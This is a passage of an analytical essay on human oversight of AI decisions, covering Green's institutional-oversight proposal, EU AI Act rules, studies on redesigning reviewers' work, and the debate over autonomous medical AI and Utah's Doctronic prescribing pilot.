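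He finds a contradiction in the Loomis case too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS scores. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use scores that are not allowed to change any.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

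One reply is that poor results under bad conditions do not show that oversight must fail. The Allegheny screeners, who had time, other records and experience, caught many scores that were too low. Langer and colleagues similarly treat effectiveness as dependent on the overseer and the working conditions. Green leaves open how far better design could improve oversight, but doubts that it could fully fix the problem. The two sides may be closer than they seem, because an agency that cannot provide these conditions would also fail Green's test.

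European law also partly closes the loophole. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that, in the Commission's view, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so an employer cannot escape the rules on high-risk systems by adding a reviewer. But in a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the oversight duties do not cover systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and asked how to interpret that exception. Articles 14 and 26 also leave open how to divide the blame when a trained overseer misses an error, so the law does not resolve Green's worry about scapegoats.

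Institutional oversight can fail too. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet concealed the use of income averaging, and public review could have exposed the flaw only if the published justification had described the method honestly.

### Redesigning the overseer's work

Most oversight research tests whether people catch errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) also asked what would make the work bearable. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had graded in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each.

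All four groups started by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't do this, and several felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant looked mainly for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about lowering students' grades. Another tried to save students from failing because of an AI error and had a better experience. Both were doing useful work, but if every reviewer preferred the second task, nobody would correct grades that were too high.

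The participants then designed paper prototypes of a better interface. One group's design started with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, so that reviewers would not feel they had to go through every test.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART, a model of work design in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They produced 12 points for designers to consider, such as letting overseers choose how to monitor the AI and showing them the effect of their corrections. Some of these goals can conflict. Several participants wanted the AI to act like a colleague, which might make the job less lonely but could also increase bias.

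The workshops explain why people might dislike checking an AI, but the researchers did not test whether the new designs would help anyone catch more errors. The 12 participants were aged 20 to 32, and their work did not affect any student's grade.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tried to strengthen the overseer's moral judgement instead. The exercises in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* draw on how early monastic communities made decisions. Each person privately considers an AI system, chooses one recommendation for reducing its risks, and reads it aloud without comment while the others write it down. Everyone then chooses a recommendation that someone else read out.

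| Pilot | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italian digital services company | 13 employees | Average ratings out of 5: comfort 4.8, ethical stimulation 4.2, usefulness 4.8 |
| AI ethics workshop | 20 researchers and professionals | Positive comments; four or five wanted to repeat the exercise elsewhere |
| German university course | 15 students | Students liked the balanced participation, but some struggled to read aloud or take notes |

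The company used the recommendations to develop its virtual assistant, so the exercise had some practical value. But only the first pilot produced questionnaire scores, and none of the pilots had a comparison group or measured whether participants became better at noticing errors or more willing to object. One student would have prioritised sustainability alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as privacy. Participants may have learned from one another, or the exercise may have encouraged them to agree.

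Moral exercises could help an overseer who has stopped caring how to use their authority, but they don't give authority to someone who lacks it. Blake and Taylor already had firm moral judgements. Helping people like them see a wrong more clearly, without letting them prevent it, might only add to their distress.

### The argument for removing the physician

If a reviewer cannot improve a system's decisions, perhaps no one should have to review them. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in JAMA in August 2026, argues for this in parts of medicine. Its lead author is the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, and his co-authors are his research assistant, Abe Baker-Butler; Neal Khosla, chief executive of the AI healthcare company Curai Health; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

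Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies they cite.

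| AI system | What researchers measured | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Favourable ratings for eliciting complaints in simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex real cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
| A voice-based insulin adviser | Median time for patients with type 2 diabetes to reach their best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

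Models newer than o3 would probably do even better. But a physician's review might still improve the results of a system that outperforms a physician working alone, so better performance alone doesn't justify removing the physician. To support removal, Emanuel and his colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person made AI's results significantly worse where AI outperformed people, although combining the two improved results where people outperformed AI.

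As an AI gets better, even rare wrong overrides can do more harm than a doctor's corrections do good. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the reviewing doctor corrects two of its five mistakes. The doctor improves the result only by wrongly overriding fewer than two of the 95 right answers, or about 2 percent. If the AI improves to 99 right answers and the doctor still catches 40 percent of its mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.4 percent.

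The dermatology experiment fits this pattern, since CORA alone did better than physicians using CORA. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute such gaps partly to algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts, and they expect deskilling to widen them.

But a physician does not have to review every answer. A hospital could let the AI handle cases where it is reliable and send physicians the cases they handle better. An AI that is better on average may still be worse on some kinds of case, so the loss in the average experiment does not rule out a well-chosen division of labour.

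### The case for keeping physicians in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA) released its own framework the same week. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients' preferences matter, but they are not evidence of which treatment is safer. The AMA represents people whose work is at stake, and two of the JAMA authors have money in AI companies, so the evidence deserves more weight than either side's motives.

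Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, defends clinical intuition in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. She recalls treating intensive care patients whose data looked stable because something seemed wrong. She believes the outcomes would have been different if she had relied on the data alone. Seeing the patient is a plausible advantage, as the case of the waterlogged sepsis patient also shows. But people may remember the times their instincts were right better than the false alarms, so we can't tell from a few memories how often intuition helps.

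A stronger objection concerns what the studies measured. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Ranji argues that doing better on a measurable task does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. Because the AI assisted clinicians, the trial does not show how AI would perform alone, but it does show why researchers should measure patient outcomes.

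The JAMA article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Some comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage. In a study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A fair test of removing physicians would compare AI alone with physicians using AI under normal working conditions, and follow real patients.

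### What removal would settle

Utah has begun testing autonomous prescribing with an AI agent from a company called Doctronic, which can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Fortune (2026), doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the AI can renew prescriptions alone and reviewers will check a random 10 percent.

Doctronic says its system agrees with clinicians 99.2 percent of the time. If that held for 10,000 renewals, there would be about 80 disagreements, and a 10 percent sample would include about eight of them. The clinician, rather than the AI, might be wrong in some of these cases. Sampling can therefore show whether the system is getting worse, but it will miss most individual mistakes.

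About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

Removing the reviewer would solve one problem, because no doctor would have to sign hundreds of renewals without time to read them or take the blame for an error they had no real chance to catch. A company could no longer present its rule as a doctor's individual judgement. Patients would know that a machine had made the decision, as long as the company told them.

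Removing the doctor would not settle who answers when a patient comes to harm. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The policy can pay an injured patient, but someone would still have to explain the decision to the patient and correct the system.

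Naming an executive as the responsible person would not be enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone who understood a system and could influence it be identifiable as responsible for its behaviour. A manager who can neither understand nor change the system does not meet this condition, and making that manager formally responsible would only move the moral crumple zone up the organisation.

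Frontline staff could also remain exposed. Robodebt removed compliance officers' checks from most decisions, but Centrelink workers still had to take calls from people who had received false debts. A hospital that removes doctors from a decision will still need someone to speak to patients who has the authority to get mistakes corrected.
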